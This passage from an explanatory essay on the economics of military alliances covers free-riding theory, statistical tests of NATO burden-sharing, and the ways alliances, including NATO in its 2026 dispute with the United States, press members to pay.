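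The vital bloc's members already spend 89% of their income on arms when they free ride, so an agreement among them could add little. It would also provoke a strong response from the latent bloc, whose members give security a low weight and so have more consumption left to give up for arms. Each of them adds 0.75 when every member of the vital bloc adds 1, while a vital member adds only 0.25 when every latent member adds 1. An agreement to end free riding in the latent bloc could therefore add a lot of arms, and the vital bloc could hardly respond.

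Ihori applied this to the Cold War. In his interpretation, NATO was the vital bloc because many of its members seriously feared the Soviet Union, and the Warsaw Pact was the latent bloc because most of its members cared more about living standards. Yet NATO never gave a strong political body control over its members' military spending, while the Pact made decisions jointly under Soviet leadership. Ihori suggested that each arrangement may have suited its bloc. He saw a similar pattern in the euro crisis, when northern creditor countries with less at stake jointly demanded reforms and the southern countries failed to unite.

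Ihori presented the Cold War case as a numerical example, and the result depends on the numbers chosen. In the calculation above, if the vital bloc's weight is 0.8 instead of 0.9, neither bloc cooperates. If it stays at 0.9 and the latent bloc's weight rises to 0.6, both cooperate. The result also depends on how willing countries are to trade consumption for security. When Ihori made them less willing than in the formula, the latent bloc no longer gained by cooperating when its rival cooperated in any of the cases he calculated.

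There are simpler explanations for the difference between the alliances. Ihori mentioned that democracies may find joint decisions harder. The Soviet Union could also impose decisions on its allies, which is different from their agreeing because they benefited. The model gives both blocs the same number of identical members and does not explain why countries join, whereas NATO had 16 members by 1982 and the Warsaw Pact had seven, and each had one superpower far stronger than the rest. The Soviet government also devoted a large part of its economy to arms, so security was probably not a secondary interest. The example is more convincing as a warning against inferring how much an alliance cares about security from how well it coordinates its spending.

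### Larger blocs and earlier moves

Bruce's objection is generally weaker for larger blocs, because they have more free riding to end and their members have more to gain from cooperating. In a 2000 article, Ihori found that countries in large blocs may be better off cooperating even if the rival's response hurts them a great deal. Ihori later wrote that the result applies especially to a bloc with more members than its rival.

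Size helps less reliably in the 2018 model, where the blocs are equally large. At w = 0.9, the gain from cooperating alone rises from about 3% with three members in each bloc to 10% with six. At w = 0.8, cooperating alone hurts a bloc of two, slightly helps one of three to twelve, and hurts any larger bloc. At w = 0.5, it never helps. This is because a bloc's net security cannot exceed 2A, however many members cooperate, while the consumption they sacrifice keeps growing.

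Ihori found in 2000 that a cooperating bloc that commits to its spending before its rival does can also do better than if neither bloc cooperated. In the worked example with w = 0.5, suppose the first bloc knows that its rival's members, who set their budgets separately, will each spend 1 + 0.75r, where r is now the first bloc's spending per member. The first bloc does best by spending 3 per member, less than the 4 each would spend if its members set their budgets separately. The rival's members then spend 3.25 each. Satisfaction rises from 6 to 6.06 in the first bloc and from 6 to 6.75 in the second.

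Allies that expect the rival to react strongly may therefore do best to use their agreement to restrain one another rather than to arm. At w = 0.9, where the rival reacts less, the leading bloc raises its spending, but only from 9.33 to 9.67. Committing to restraint is hard, because once the rival has settled at 3.25 in the first example, the cooperating allies would prefer to spend about 5.6 each. A rival that expects this will not hold back.

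### Deterrence and war

A more basic objection is that the model leaves out war. In it, two blocs that each spend 4 per country are as safe as two that each spend 8, and a bloc with very little net security suffers only from feeling insecure. Real alliances arm partly to make an attack fail, or to make it so damaging to the attacker that nobody tries. If 4 is too little to hold the front against a surprise attack, the lower spending caused by free riding could lead to an invasion. But if war comes anyway, larger arsenals may make it more destructive. The case for ending free riding is therefore stronger when the main danger is a deliberate attack on a weakly defended ally than when both sides are arming out of fear.

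*Asymmetric burden-sharing and the restraining and deterrence effects of alliances* (Iwanami, 2024) includes some of what Ihori left out. In its model, a superpower decides whether to form an alliance and how much of the burden to carry. If the prospective ally can arm cheaply, the superpower may take on a disproportionate share to dissuade it from overturning the status quo. If arming is expensive for the ally, the superpower supplies just enough to persuade the ally to build up its own forces and deter an attack. In the second case, the alliance becomes stronger without provoking its rival, because the ally is still too weak to act alone. More allied arms need not start a race if the rival can see that they are of little use for attacking it.

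Some evidence suggests that a firmer alliance can coincide with lower military spending by both an ally and its rivals. DiGiuseppe and Shea (2021), in *Alliances, signals of support, and military effort*, examined allies of the United States between 1960 and 2010. An American alliance by itself had a negligible effect on an ally's military spending. Both allies and their rivals spent less when the United States also showed its support in costly ways, such as stationing troops.

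The pooled equations would predict this pattern if American support raises an ally's pooling weight, because the ally then buys less and its rival has less to react to. DiGiuseppe and Shea instead attributed it to deterrence, because a rival that expects American intervention is less likely to prepare for war. Both explanations may be right. The United States also chooses where to send troops according to its own priorities, so some of the difference may come from the kinds of countries it supports most. The finding is evidence against the idea that strengthening an alliance always provokes its rivals. It does not directly test Bruce's objection, since a promise of American help is not an agreement among allies to spend more.

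## What military spending records show about free riding

If allies free ride, larger members of an alliance should carry heavier burdens than smaller ones, and each member should spend less when the others spend more. Economists have looked for both patterns in military budgets. Olson and Zeckhauser began in 1966 with one year of NATO figures, and the newest studies cover almost half a century of NATO spending.

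### Fourteen allies in 1964

Olson and Zeckhauser ranked 14 NATO members by the size of their economies and by the share of income they spent on defence. A *rank correlation* measures how closely two such lists agree. It is 1 if they are in the same order, −1 if one reverses the other, and near 0 if they are unrelated. The correlation for 1964 was 0.49. A positive correlation that large would occur by chance less than one time in twenty if size and burden were unrelated, which meets the usual threshold for statistical significance. Separate figures for 1960 gave a correlation of 0.635.

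Larger members often had higher incomes per person too, and rich countries might be willing to spend a larger share of their income on defence. To check this, Olson and Zeckhauser held income per person constant, and a second measure of correlation rose slightly, from 0.38 to 0.45.

The 1964 result depends heavily on a few countries, however, as recalculating it from their table shows:

| Countries included | Rank correlation |
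|---|---|
| All 14 | 0.49 |
| Without Luxembourg | 0.36 |
| Without the United States | 0.36 |
| Without either | 0.19 |
| Without Portugal | 0.73 |

With 14 countries, a correlation has to reach about 0.46 to be statistically significant. The United States, with the largest economy and the heaviest burden, and Luxembourg, with the smallest economy and the lightest burden, strengthened the correlation between economic size and burden. Among the other twelve allies, size and burden were barely related. Portugal weakened the correlation because it had the second-smallest economy and the second-heaviest burden.

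Portugal could arguably be left out because it was fighting in Angola for reasons of its own, but the same argument applies to the United States. *On Sharing NATO Defense Burdens in the 1990s and Beyond* (Sandler and Murdoch, 2000) notes that European governments have long answered American complaints by pointing out how much of the American budget serves purposes outside Europe.

Political attitudes might also explain the pattern. Many observers in the 1960s thought that anti-communism was strongest in NATO's richest members, which were also its largest, and that people in small countries were more attracted to neutrality. Olson and Zeckhauser suspected that size caused these attitudes, because a small country whose sacrifices hardly affect the balance of power has good reason to prefer a passive foreign policy. One year's figures cannot settle this, or show whether Luxembourg was free riding.

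Olson and Zeckhauser's best evidence comes from comparing NATO members' military budgets with their payments for shared facilities, such as pipelines and supply depots. Members pay for these facilities by agreed percentages, so each pays part of the cost of every addition. In 1960 the United States earned 63% of the allies' combined national income and accounted for 74% of their military budgets, but paid only 37% of the cost of shared facilities. Norway earned 0.5% of the income, accounted for 0.3% of the military budgets and paid 2.2% of the cost of the facilities. Members with higher national incomes tended to spend a smaller share of their income on shared facilities (rank correlation −0.54).

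Differences in ideology or wealth cannot easily explain this reversal, because the countries and the year are the same, but private benefits might. The facilities were all in continental Europe, building them brought in foreign currency, and they eventually became the host country's property. They were also cheap enough that a small member could gain some prestige by offering to pay more than its share. The comparison is therefore good evidence that incentives affect who pays, but it does not isolate the effect of sharing the cost of each addition.

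Results from outside NATO were mixed. Among 97 members of the United Nations, those with larger economies tended to do better at paying what they owed, with a rank correlation of 0.40. Foreign aid as a share of income had a correlation with the size of the donor's economy of 0.77 in one set of figures and 0.44 in another, though the second was not significant with only 12 donors. Olson and Zeckhauser thought that many donors cared mainly about their own former colonies, which would give even small donors a reason to contribute.

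### The full-income test

Economists can also test whether allied defence is a pure public good or yields joint products. If it is a pure public good, a dollar of spill-in is worth as much to a country as a dollar of income, as long as the country still buys some defence itself. Adding the two together gives the country's *full income*, I + Q₋ᵢ. The reaction function from the pure public-good model then becomes

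q + Q₋ᵢ = w(I + Q₋ᵢ)

The total defence a country wants depends only on its full income. With a security weight of 0.1, a country with an income of 98 and a spill-in of 2 wants a total of 10, and so does a country with an income of 95 and a spill-in of 5.

With joint products, it also matters how much of the full income comes from allies, because they cannot supply the private benefits. Under the joint-product formula used earlier, the first country gets 12.3 units of total defence and the second gets 13.1, although both have a full income of 100. A statistician can therefore test the pure public-good model by predicting total defence from full income, then adding the spill-in as a separate factor. If the spill-in improves the prediction, the model is wrong.

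Sandler and Murdoch ran this test in 1990 on ten NATO allies from 1956 to 1987, and the results favoured joint products. They also tested whether the allies behaved as if they had agreed to divide costs according to benefits, as Olson and Zeckhauser had proposed. The evidence favoured uncoordinated choice, in which each country takes the others' spending as given.

The test is better at rejecting the pure public-good model than at confirming the alternative. Suppose a government ignores its allies and spends 4% of its income on defence every year out of habit. Each dollar of spill-in then adds a full dollar to total defence, so the spill-in will improve the prediction even if the government gets no private benefit from its forces. A country that counts only part of its allies' arms as its own would fail the test for a similar reason.

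### After flexible response

Joint-product theory predicts that free riding should have declined once NATO moved from massive retaliation to flexible response. In 1984, Murdoch and Sandler tested this prediction. According to Sandler and Shimizu's *NATO Burden Sharing 1999–2010*, they related each ally's spending to its income and its allies' earlier spending, and allowed the response to allies' spending to shift when the doctrine changed. They found that allies responded more positively to each other's spending under the new doctrine.

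A country's response to its allies' military spending can become more positive and still be negative. For example, a country that used to cut 50 cents for every dollar its allies added might now cut 10 cents. The timing is also ambiguous. NATO changed its doctrine partly because Soviet nuclear forces were growing, and that growth could have affected budgets even without the new doctrine.

The correlation between size and burden weakened at about the same time. Sandler and Shimizu review several studies that found it significant in the 1950s and early 1960s but not after 1966 or 1967, except in 1973. Another study used a different method and found no significant relationship after 1968. Sandler and Murdoch found no significant correlation in any year from 1988 to 1999.

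Sandler and Shimizu continued the series to 2010. They also calculated it with income per person held constant, and then with the length of each country's exposed borders held constant as well, meaning its coastline and its land borders with countries outside NATO:

| Year | Simple correlation | Income per person held constant | Exposed borders also held constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1999 | 0.14 | 0.23 | 0.13 |
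| 2004 | 0.14 | 0.39 | 0.15 |
| 2009 | −0.02 | 0.23 | −0.03 |
| 2010 | 0.27 | 0.36 | 0.22 |

Sandler and Shimizu calculated 36 correlations for the twelve years, and only the 0.39 for 2004 is significant at the usual threshold. Chance could easily produce one such result in 36. They saw a first hint of renewed exploitation in 2010, when many of the poorer members cut their budgets sharply, but they wanted more years of data before relying on it.

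Rank correlations also ignore amounts, so they obscure the largest change of the period. Between 1999 and 2010, American military spending rose from 3.0% to 4.6% of national income, and from 55.5% to 70.4% of NATO's total. In the rankings, the United States only moved from third-heaviest burden to first, passing Greece and Turkey. A lack of correlation across the whole alliance is therefore weak evidence about whether the other members were relying more on the United States.

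Using the correlation to predict what new members will do is also risky. Sandler and Murdoch estimated in 2000 how various enlargements would affect burden-sharing, assuming that new members would keep spending the same share of their income. They thought the Baltic states were unlikely to join and that their entry would make burdens more unequal. All three joined in 2004, and they now have some of the heaviest burdens in the alliance.

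### Comparing burdens with benefits

Researchers can test whether each ally pays in proportion to what it gains, rather than whether large allies pay more than small ones. Nobody can observe these gains directly, so researchers have usually estimated them by averaging an ally's shares of NATO's total income, population and exposed borders. They then compare this estimate with the ally's share of NATO's military spending. A close match would suggest joint products, since countries would be paying for benefits they can get only by paying.

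By this measure, burdens matched benefits in 1965, 1970, 1975, 1980 and 1990, but not in 1985, at the height of President Reagan's military build-up. Sandler and Murdoch found a match in every year of the 1990s. Sandler and Shimizu found that the match disappeared after 2002. They attributed this to NATO's enlargement, the war on terror and missions far from Europe.

A "match" here means only that the statistical test did not detect a difference, and the test can miss very large ones. With terrorist attacks added to the measure of benefits, the United States provided 55.5% of spending in 1999 and received 25.7% of the benefits, while Canada provided 2.0% and received 17.3%. The mismatch was still not statistically significant. The test compares the ranks of the gaps, so the American gap of 30 percentage points counts for one rank more than the Canadian gap of 15.

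The measure of benefits is also crude. Canada's share of the measured benefits is high because it has a long coastline, although nobody is likely to invade most of it. Greece's share rose from 1.6% in 2006 to 13.1% in 2010, largely because the number of terrorist attacks on its soil changed, but its actual benefit from NATO probably did not grow eightfold in those four years.

### The size of the response

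Recent studies examine more directly how each ally responds to the others' spending. They usually weight that spending by distance, so for Poland, German spending counts more than Canadian spending. *A spatiotemporal analysis of NATO member states' defense spending* (Kuokštytė and Kuokštis, 2024) applies this method to 27 allies from 1975 to 2021. It also accounts for the fact that each year's budget usually resembles the last, which earlier studies of this kind had left out.

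They found that if all the other allies permanently raise their spending by 1%, an average ally cuts its own by 0.016% in the same year and by a cumulative 0.21 to 0.31% over fifteen years. If they had not accounted for the previous year's budget, the immediate cut would have appeared about three times as large.

Kuokštytė and Kuokštis conclude that some of the concern about free riding may have been justified, but the effect is small in money. Suppose a country spends $10 billion and its allies spend $1,000 billion. If the allies add $10 billion, these estimates imply that the country will cut its own budget by $21 million to $31 million over fifteen years. In the pure public-good model with a security weight of 0.1, it would cut $9 billion. A doubling of allied spending would have a more noticeable effect, lowering the country's own spending by 14 to 19% if the same percentages hold for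 such a large change.

The fifteen-year figure also depends on how persistent budgets are. An initial cut of 0.016% adds up to about 0.21% over fifteen years if 98% of any change carries over to the next year, but only 0.13% if 90% does. Budgets can persist for many reasons unrelated to allies, such as long contracts and pension promises, so the immediate response is more direct evidence of free riding than the fifteen-year figure.

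The main result held when Kuokštytė and Kuokštis removed the United States from the sample and when they treated it as every member's closest ally. It also held when they added Russian military spending and, as a rough indicator of American pressure, the support that host countries give to American troops.

Other recent studies find effects in the same direction. In *NATO Security Burden Sharing, 1991–2020*, Kim and Sandler (2024) measured contributions more broadly by adding foreign aid and UN peacekeeping to military spending. Kuokštytė and Kuokštis include this paper among the studies that find a significant negative response. In *A spatial analysis of NATO burden sharing at the operational levels*, George and Sandler (2024) divided the budgets for 1991–2022 into categories and found the most free riding in equipment, followed by operations and maintenance, and then personnel.

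That order is roughly what joint-product theory predicts, because soldiers can also deal with floods or unrest at home, while an ally's advanced aircraft may be a good substitute for one's own. There could also be a simpler explanation. A government that needs to save money can postpone buying aircraft more easily than it can dismiss soldiers, whatever its allies are doing.

### Democratic allies and defence networks

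Studies of more countries suggest that the response depends on who the allies are. In *Arms versus Democratic Allies*, DiGiuseppe and Poast argue that earlier research reached conflicting results on whether alliances replace arms because it ignored the allies' political systems. They expected democracies to be more credible allies, so a country allied with one could more safely reduce its own forces. In data on military spending and defence pacts from 1950 to 2001, they found that alliances with democracies were associated with lower military spending. They tried to account for the possibility that countries planning to spend less are more likely to seek such allies.

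In the terms used earlier, a democratic ally would have a higher pooling weight. This fits DiGiuseppe and Shea's finding that an American alliance had little effect on an ally's spending unless the United States backed it with costly signs of support. Both results suggest that formal membership is a poor guide to how much protection a government thinks it has.

Lower spending can also mean that allies are using their money better. In *Free Riding, Network Effects, and Burden Sharing in Defense Cooperation Networks*, Kinne and Kang (2023) studied bilateral defence cooperation agreements, which cover matters such as training, arms trade and shared intelligence but do not require the partners to defend each other. Each agreement tends to raise spending, because cooperation costs money and either partner can punish the other for free riding by withdrawing its own effort.

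When a country's partners also have agreements with one another, however, the country tends to spend less. Kinne and Kang considered two explanations: dense networks might make free riding harder to punish, or they might let countries adopt common standards and avoid duplicating work. For example, the United States has had different rules for sharing secrets with Japan and with South Korea, partly because those two lacked common standards with each other. This slowed the exchange of information about North Korea. Kinne and Kang used a computer simulation to derive predictions from each explanation, then compared them with actual agreements and budgets. The evidence pointed more to efficiency than to free riding.

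Most tests of free riding cannot distinguish it from savings that allies make by sharing resources. If two allies begin to share a repair depot and each saves $50 million, their budgets fall just as they would if each had decided to rely more on the other's army.

### Shared threats and simultaneous choices

A common threat can hide free riding by raising allies' spending at the same time. Suppose two allies have incomes of 100 each and treat each other's arms as a pure public good. If the threat grows and raises the weight each puts on security from 0.10 to 0.15, each increases its spending from 5.3 to 8.1. Each is still free riding heavily, since it would spend 15 if it were alone, but someone comparing the two budgets over time might conclude that the allies match each other.

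Threats appear to strongly affect military budgets. In *The Effects of the International Security Environment on National Military Expenditures*, Nordhaus, Oneal and Russett (2012) studied 165 countries from 1950 to 2000. They estimated each country's risk of being drawn into a deadly international dispute, then used that risk to explain its military spending. A one-percentage-point rise in risk was associated with about 3% more spending. Kuokštytė and Kuokštis note that worldwide studies tend to find countries raising their spending together, as in an arms race, while studies of NATO find the opposite.

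Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 gave European allies a reason to spend more on defence, even though American protection gave them a reason to spend less. The Atlantic Council, an American think tank, describes the circumstances as ideal for free riding. In 2021 the United States had spent $766 billion on defence, more than twice as much as the rest of NATO combined, and President Biden repeatedly promised to defend the allies. Yet European spending increased. This is strong evidence that allied spending is not the main driver of European budgets. It does not show that free riding stopped, because those budgets might have grown even faster without American protection.

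Allies can also appear to be free riding when they just face different threats. After 2001, American spending rose because of the wars in Afghanistan and Iraq, while Germany's fell from 1.45% of national income to 1.28% in 2007. German governments may have relied on the American build-up, or they may have seen little danger at home. Kuokštytė and Kuokštis reduce this problem by allowing for permanent differences between countries and gradual trends over time. But no controls can fully capture how threatened each government felt in a given year, and their data end before the invasion.

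Another difficulty is that allies respond to each other at the same time. Suppose country A sets its budget without regard to B, while B cuts its own by $0.90 for every $1 that A adds. If A's budget varies from year to year for domestic reasons, the two budgets will move in opposite directions. Someone who uses B's spending to explain A's will find that A spends about $1.10 less for every extra $1 that B spends, and will wrongly conclude that A is the free rider.

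Using allies' spending from the previous year helps only a little, because budgets change slowly and last year's figure is nearly the same as this year's. The newer studies estimate all the allies' responses together, which deals with the problem directly if the researchers have correctly assumed how much each ally matters to each of the others. The distance between two capitals is a reasonable guide to how much one ally's tank brigades matter to the other, but a poor guide for nuclear weapons.

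### What budgets leave out

Budgets are also an imperfect measure of what allies contribute. Greece has long had one of NATO's heaviest military spending burdens, mostly because of its rivalry with Turkey, another member. Yet in budget comparisons this spending counts as a large contribution to common defence.

Countries with similar burdens may also buy very different forces. In 2009 the United States spent $79 billion on military research and development, compared with €3.7 billion in France and €1.1 billion in Germany, and most other members spent almost nothing. By Sandler and Shimizu's count, only 13 of NATO's 28 members had all-weather combat aircraft at the end of 2010. Poorer members therefore could not have taken over much of the bombing in Libya in 2011, even if willing.

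Some contributions do not appear in military budgets. *Pulling Their Weight*, from the American research institute CSIS, proposes a broader measure that would count aid to Ukraine, spending on resilience in a crisis, and the cost of giving up Russian energy. But broader measures need not favour allies with small armies. When Sandler and Shimizu added foreign aid and UN peacekeeping to military spending and controlled for other influences, they found evidence that richer members carried a disproportionate burden from 2004 onwards.

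The strongest doubts about free riding concern governments' motives. Lanoszka (2015), in *Do Allies Really Free Ride?*, argues that a government that appears to free ride may simply see little danger, in which case it would spend little even without allies. He also thinks governments are unlikely to entrust their survival to others willingly, because allies often break their promises. During the Cold War, even West Germany and Italy considered acquiring nuclear weapons, partly because they doubted American guarantees.

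The United States then pressed its allies to give up such plans. In Lanoszka's view, their later dependence was part of a bargain that Washington wanted, since the spread of nuclear weapons would have limited its power. A statistical test cannot distinguish such a bargain from free riding, because an ally that cancels a nuclear programme in exchange for American protection also spends less and relies more on the United States.

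Lanoszka's argument is less convincing when he points out that small allies could add little to the military balance even if they paid more. This may be a good reason for the United States not to worry about them, but it cannot show that they are not free riding, because Olson and Zeckhauser use the same point to explain why small allies free ride. A government that distrusts its allies can also free ride, by keeping enough forces to guard against abandonment but fewer than it would buy without an alliance.

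### Which findings hold up

The safest conclusion is that NATO is not the pure public good that the simplest theory assumes. In that theory, a small ally would cut its military spending by nearly a dollar for every dollar the others add. Kuokštytė and Kuokštis estimate a cut about 300 times smaller for the $10 billion country, and only enormous measurement errors could explain that gap. The full-income test supports the same conclusion, although it cannot separate the effect of private benefits from that of habit or doubts about allies.

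Several researchers, using different methods and overlapping data, found that the link between size and burden weakened after the mid-1960s, so this too is well established. The cause is less certain. Flexible response is a plausible explanation, but NATO changed its doctrine only once, so there is no second case to check it against.

There is reasonably good evidence that since 1975 NATO members have spent somewhat less when their allies spent more. Studies find an effect in the same direction using different measures of spending and different assumptions about which allies matter. But these studies use similar methods and much the same budget data, so they do not independently confirm one another, and the size of the effect could easily be wrong by a factor of two or three. They also estimate an average, which cannot show whether a particular government is free riding. Showing that would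 require evidence of how the government made its decisions, such as cabinet papers in which ministers justify a cut by pointing to an ally's forces.

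## How alliances get members to pay

Governments usually ask an ally to pay more without waiting for proof that it is free riding. NATO's members have tried agreed cost shares, direct bills, spending targets and threats to withdraw protection, each of which addresses a different part of the problem.

### Cost-sharing formulas

NATO members split the price of shared facilities by agreed percentages, so each member pays only a fraction of the price of each addition. At its 1960 share of 2.2%, Norway would have paid $2.2 million toward a $100 million depot, so it would have had reason to support the depot if it was worth more than that to Norway.

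Both allies can gain even if the percentages don't match their benefits exactly. Suppose the two allies with incomes of 100 and 95 agree that the larger will pay 60% of every unit and the smaller 40%. The larger then wants a total of 16.7 and the smaller wants 23.8. If either can veto an increase, they will stop at 16.7. That is less than the best total of 19.5, but both are better off than they were under free riding. The smaller ally would refuse a split in exact proportion to benefits, so a formula that overcharges the larger one may be easier to agree on.

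Common funding amounts to only about 0.3% of what NATO's members spend on defence. To pay for brigades this way, members would have to agree on which brigades to raise, where to put them and who could order them into battle. Sharing costs by formula also gives members a reason to propose facilities that mainly benefit themselves. With a 2.2% share, Norway would pay $2.2 million towards a $100 million port. If the port was worth $10 million to Norway, Norway would gain even if it was worth nothing to anyone else, so the other members need a way to refuse.

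### Sending the bill

When an American-led coalition drove Iraq out of Kuwait in 1991, the war added about $61 billion to American defence costs. The United States paid only about $8 billion of this. Saudi Arabia and Kuwait paid more than half of the total, and Japan and Germany, which did not fight, paid most of the rest.

This war was easy to charge for because its cost was separate from the ordinary defence budget and because Saudi Arabia and Kuwait had their own territory at stake. But the $61 billion did not include the decades of spending that had built the American forces. Peacetime deterrence is much harder to charge for, since nobody can say which attack it prevented, and an ally that refuses to pay is still protected.

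Troops stationed in a particular country are easier to charge for because their government can move them. This makes them closer to a *club good*, which members share but can withhold from those who don't pay. The National Interest's *The U.S. Burden-Sharing Dilemma* reports that President Kennedy threatened to withdraw American troops from West Germany to get compensation for the cost of keeping them there. The Straits Times' *Pentagon eyes smaller troop cuts across Europe in reversal* reports that in 2026, countries bordering Russia offered to pay some of the cost of strengthening American forces on NATO's eastern flank. The risk is that troops will go to the allies that can pay the most, which may not be the ones in most danger.

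### Spending targets

In 2014 NATO's members set a guideline of 2% of gross domestic product for defence, to be met by 2024. At their 2025 summit in The Hague they agreed to spend 3.5% on core defence, such as weapons and troops, and another 1.5% on related investment, such as cybersecurity. Both parts are due by 2035. Figures that NATO published in July 2026 show how far members expect to get this year:

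| Target | Deadline | Members expected to meet it in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2024 | All except Slovenia (and Iceland, which has no armed forces) |
| 3.5% core defence | 2035 | Lithuania, Estonia, Latvia, Poland and Greece |
| 1.5% related investment | 2035 | 17 members |

The United States itself spends 3.17% of GDP, below the new core target of 3.5%. Reuters' *Five NATO members seen to spend over 3.5% of GDP* (2026) gives 2.69% for Germany, 2.56% for Britain and 2.22% for France. The European allies and Canada will together spend $777 billion in 2026, 11% more than in 2025, according to APA's *Fünf NATO-Mitgliedstaaten erreichen 2026 Fünf-Prozent-Ziel* (2026). Reaching 3.5% would cost them roughly another $300 billion a year at their present GDP.

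A target makes burdens easy to compare, so a government can see whether its allies are keeping their side of the agreement. Unlike a cost-sharing formula, it does not change the price of defence. If the allies with incomes of 100 and 95 both adopted a target of 10%, they would provide 19.5, the best total. But each would still pay the full cost of its own forces, so if the larger ally spent 10, the smaller would prefer to spend 0.5 instead of 9.5. NATO has no penalty for missing a target, so it has to rely on embarrassment and American displeasure to get members to comply.

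A spending target also encourages relabelling, because it measures money rather than military strength. A country with an income of $500 billion that spends 1.9% of it on defence can reach 2% by buying another $500 million of equipment, or by reclassifying $500 million of another ministry's spending that arguably belongs under defence. Reclassifying costs taxpayers nothing and adds nothing to the alliance's forces. A government could also raise military pensions, which NATO counts as defence spending, without adding any soldiers.

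The 1.5% category gives governments more room for this, since it includes things they would often pay for anyway. Seventeen members will meet that target nine years early, while only five will meet the core target by then. This would be expected if they are counting existing programmes, but the 1.5% target may also just be easier to meet. NATO could instead set targets for results, such as brigades ready to move within 30 days, but someone would have to inspect the brigades to check that they were ready.

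Sources can disagree even on whether an ally met the 2% target. In April 2026 the Atlantic Council's *NATO defense spending tracker* (2025) reported that every ally had exceeded it in 2025, but NATO's July figures put Albania at 1.48%, Slovenia at 1.57% and the Czech Republic at 1.86%. Petr Fiala's Czech government had said that it met the target. His successor, Andrej Babiš, said that by NATO's assessment it had not, and NATO's secretary general, Mark Rutte, confirmed this in June, according to Novinky's *NATO dalo definitivně za pravdu Babišovi. Fialova vláda loni závazky nesplnila* (2026).

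The Czech shortfall was only 0.14% of national income, small enough that a difference in accounting could matter. New governments also have a reason to find shortfalls they can blame on their predecessors. In July NATO projected that the Czech Republic would spend more than 2% of national income on defence in 2026. The next day, Radio Prague International's *Czechia will miss NATO's 2% defence spending target this year, Babiš says* (2026) reported that the prime minister expected to miss the 2% target.

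Targets seem to influence what governments report. Belgium, Spain, the Czech Republic, Portugal and Italy are all expected to spend between 2% and 2.1% of GDP this year. Five countries with such different incomes and locations would be unlikely to choose nearly the same share without a guideline. The figures don't show how much of the increase needed to reach that level added military strength.

### Withdrawing protection, or threatening to

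*Achieving burden-sharing* (Blankenship, 2025) compares two ways the United States can make free riding riskier for its allies. The US can reduce its protection whatever they do, for example by bringing troops home (*retrenchment*), or threaten to reduce it unless they spend more (*conditionality*).

Threatening to withdraw protection from allies that don't pay works best when an ally believes the United States might leave, would suffer badly if it did, and trusts it to stay if the ally pays. Blankenship considers the damage from abandonment more important than its likelihood, since even a small chance of being abandoned alarms a country with a much stronger enemy on its border.

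The earlier example of abandonment supports this. The country with an income of 50 spends 2 if it sees a one-in-six chance of being abandoned whatever it does. If it could remove that chance by meeting its ally's demand, it would agree to spend up to about 5.5, nearly as much as the 6 it would spend with no ally. If it were certain that refusing meant abandonment, it would agree to spend up to 13.5. A threat can therefore be quite effective even if the country doubts it will be carried out, but most of the effect disappears if the country thinks it may be abandoned even after it pays.

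American experience during the Cold War broadly fits. In the early 1970s President Nixon told NATO allies that spending more was their best hope of preventing the troop withdrawals that Congress demanded, and West Germany in particular spent more. President Carter promised to withdraw ground forces from South Korea. His own officials and Congress stopped him, but the South Koreans were worried enough to raise defence spending to 6% of national income. In the 1960s, by contrast, American pressure on Britain to keep its forces in Asia achieved little.

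Allies may also respond to a threatened withdrawal by doing less. Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, observed that the more Americans called for withdrawal, the less the allies wanted to build up their forces, because they feared a buildup would justify further American cuts. A promise to stay would reassure them, but it would also make the next threat less believable. Allies who expect the demands to keep growing also have a reason to resist the first one.

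Retrenchment avoids these problems because the allies no longer have to guess whether the United States will really leave. But if it leaves before they have rearmed, an enemy may attack before they are ready, and if it waits for them to rearm, they have a reason to delay. Blankenship thinks retrenchment is most useful when allies don't believe American threats, or when there is little danger while they rearm. He thinks conditionality is more useful when a powerful enemy makes the United States unwilling to leave. He found little evidence that compares the two directly. Neither is likely to get a country to spend more on defense if it sees no serious threat.

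### Allies who could manage alone

In his book on American alliances, Blankenship argues that a large ally often does not want the others to pay more, contrary to what Olson and Zeckhauser assumed. The allies most able to pay are also the most able to defend themselves, and allies that can defend themselves have less reason to follow American wishes. The United States may therefore prefer that its strongest allies do not pay fully.

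The Nixon administration wanted Asian allies to take over more of their own defence but did not ask Japan for a much larger military role. In the 1990s and 2000s, American officials were also unenthusiastic about plans for a united European defence, and the first Trump administration later objected to a European defence fund. A protector may tolerate low spending in return for military bases, favourable trade agreements or a promise not to build nuclear weapons.

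E-International Relations' *What Do We Know about Alliances and Military Spending?* compares Japan with South Korea in the 1970s. Japan's economy was 25 times larger and the two hosted the same number of American troops, yet the United States had much more success getting South Korea to pay. The Americans may have been reluctant to push Japan. Their threats would also have frightened Japan less, because South Korea shared a land border with its enemy and Japan did not. The best evidence for reluctance is that American officials sometimes chose not to ask. A lack of leverage does not fully explain that choice, although officials may also avoid requests they expect an ally to refuse.

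Blankenship thinks a strong common enemy makes a protector more willing to accept independent allies, as when the United States grudgingly supported West German rearmament. A protector may also be more willing if it needs its forces elsewhere, as the American government said it did in 2026.

### The dispute of 2026

In June 2026 the United States combined retrenchment with conditionality. On 3 June it told its allies that in a crisis it would no longer supply forces including an aircraft carrier, refuelling planes and dozens of fighter jets. Two weeks later the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced a six-month review of American forces in Europe and said its outcome would depend on how quickly Europe took over its own defence. The Irish Times' *Pete Hegseth announces new review of US troop deployments in Europe* (2026) reports that he warned "free-riding" allies to meet their spending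 commitments.

Rutte replied that the European allies and Canada had spent $90 billion more in 2025 than in 2024, a rise of 20%. ABC News' *Pentagon chief lashes out at NATO allies* (2026), which reported the exchange, judged that Hegseth had largely mischaracterised current European policy. In July, Rutte said the European allies and Canada were on track to match US defence spending, according to RFE/RL's *Rutte Says NATO Allies On Track To Match US Defense Spending*.

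Both sides were partly right. European spending was rising fast, but that did not prove free riding had ended, and Europe still relied on the United States for the kinds of forces that Washington had just withdrawn from NATO's plans.

The dispute was also about Iran. Hegseth called it "shameful" that some allies had refused to let American forces use bases for attacks on Iran. His under secretary, Elbridge Colby, argued that Europe too had an interest in stopping Iran from getting a nuclear weapon. This is a free-riding argument in the economists' sense, but it assumes that the war benefited Europe, and the United States had started it without consulting the allies.

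*US defense review presses NATO allies* (Cook, 2026) reports that the Pentagon sent allies a questionnaire asking about their plans to take over Europe's conventional defence and whether they would give American forces unrestricted use of their bases and airspace. Blankenship's argument suggests that these aims conflict, because European allies that need less American protection can more easily refuse such requests.

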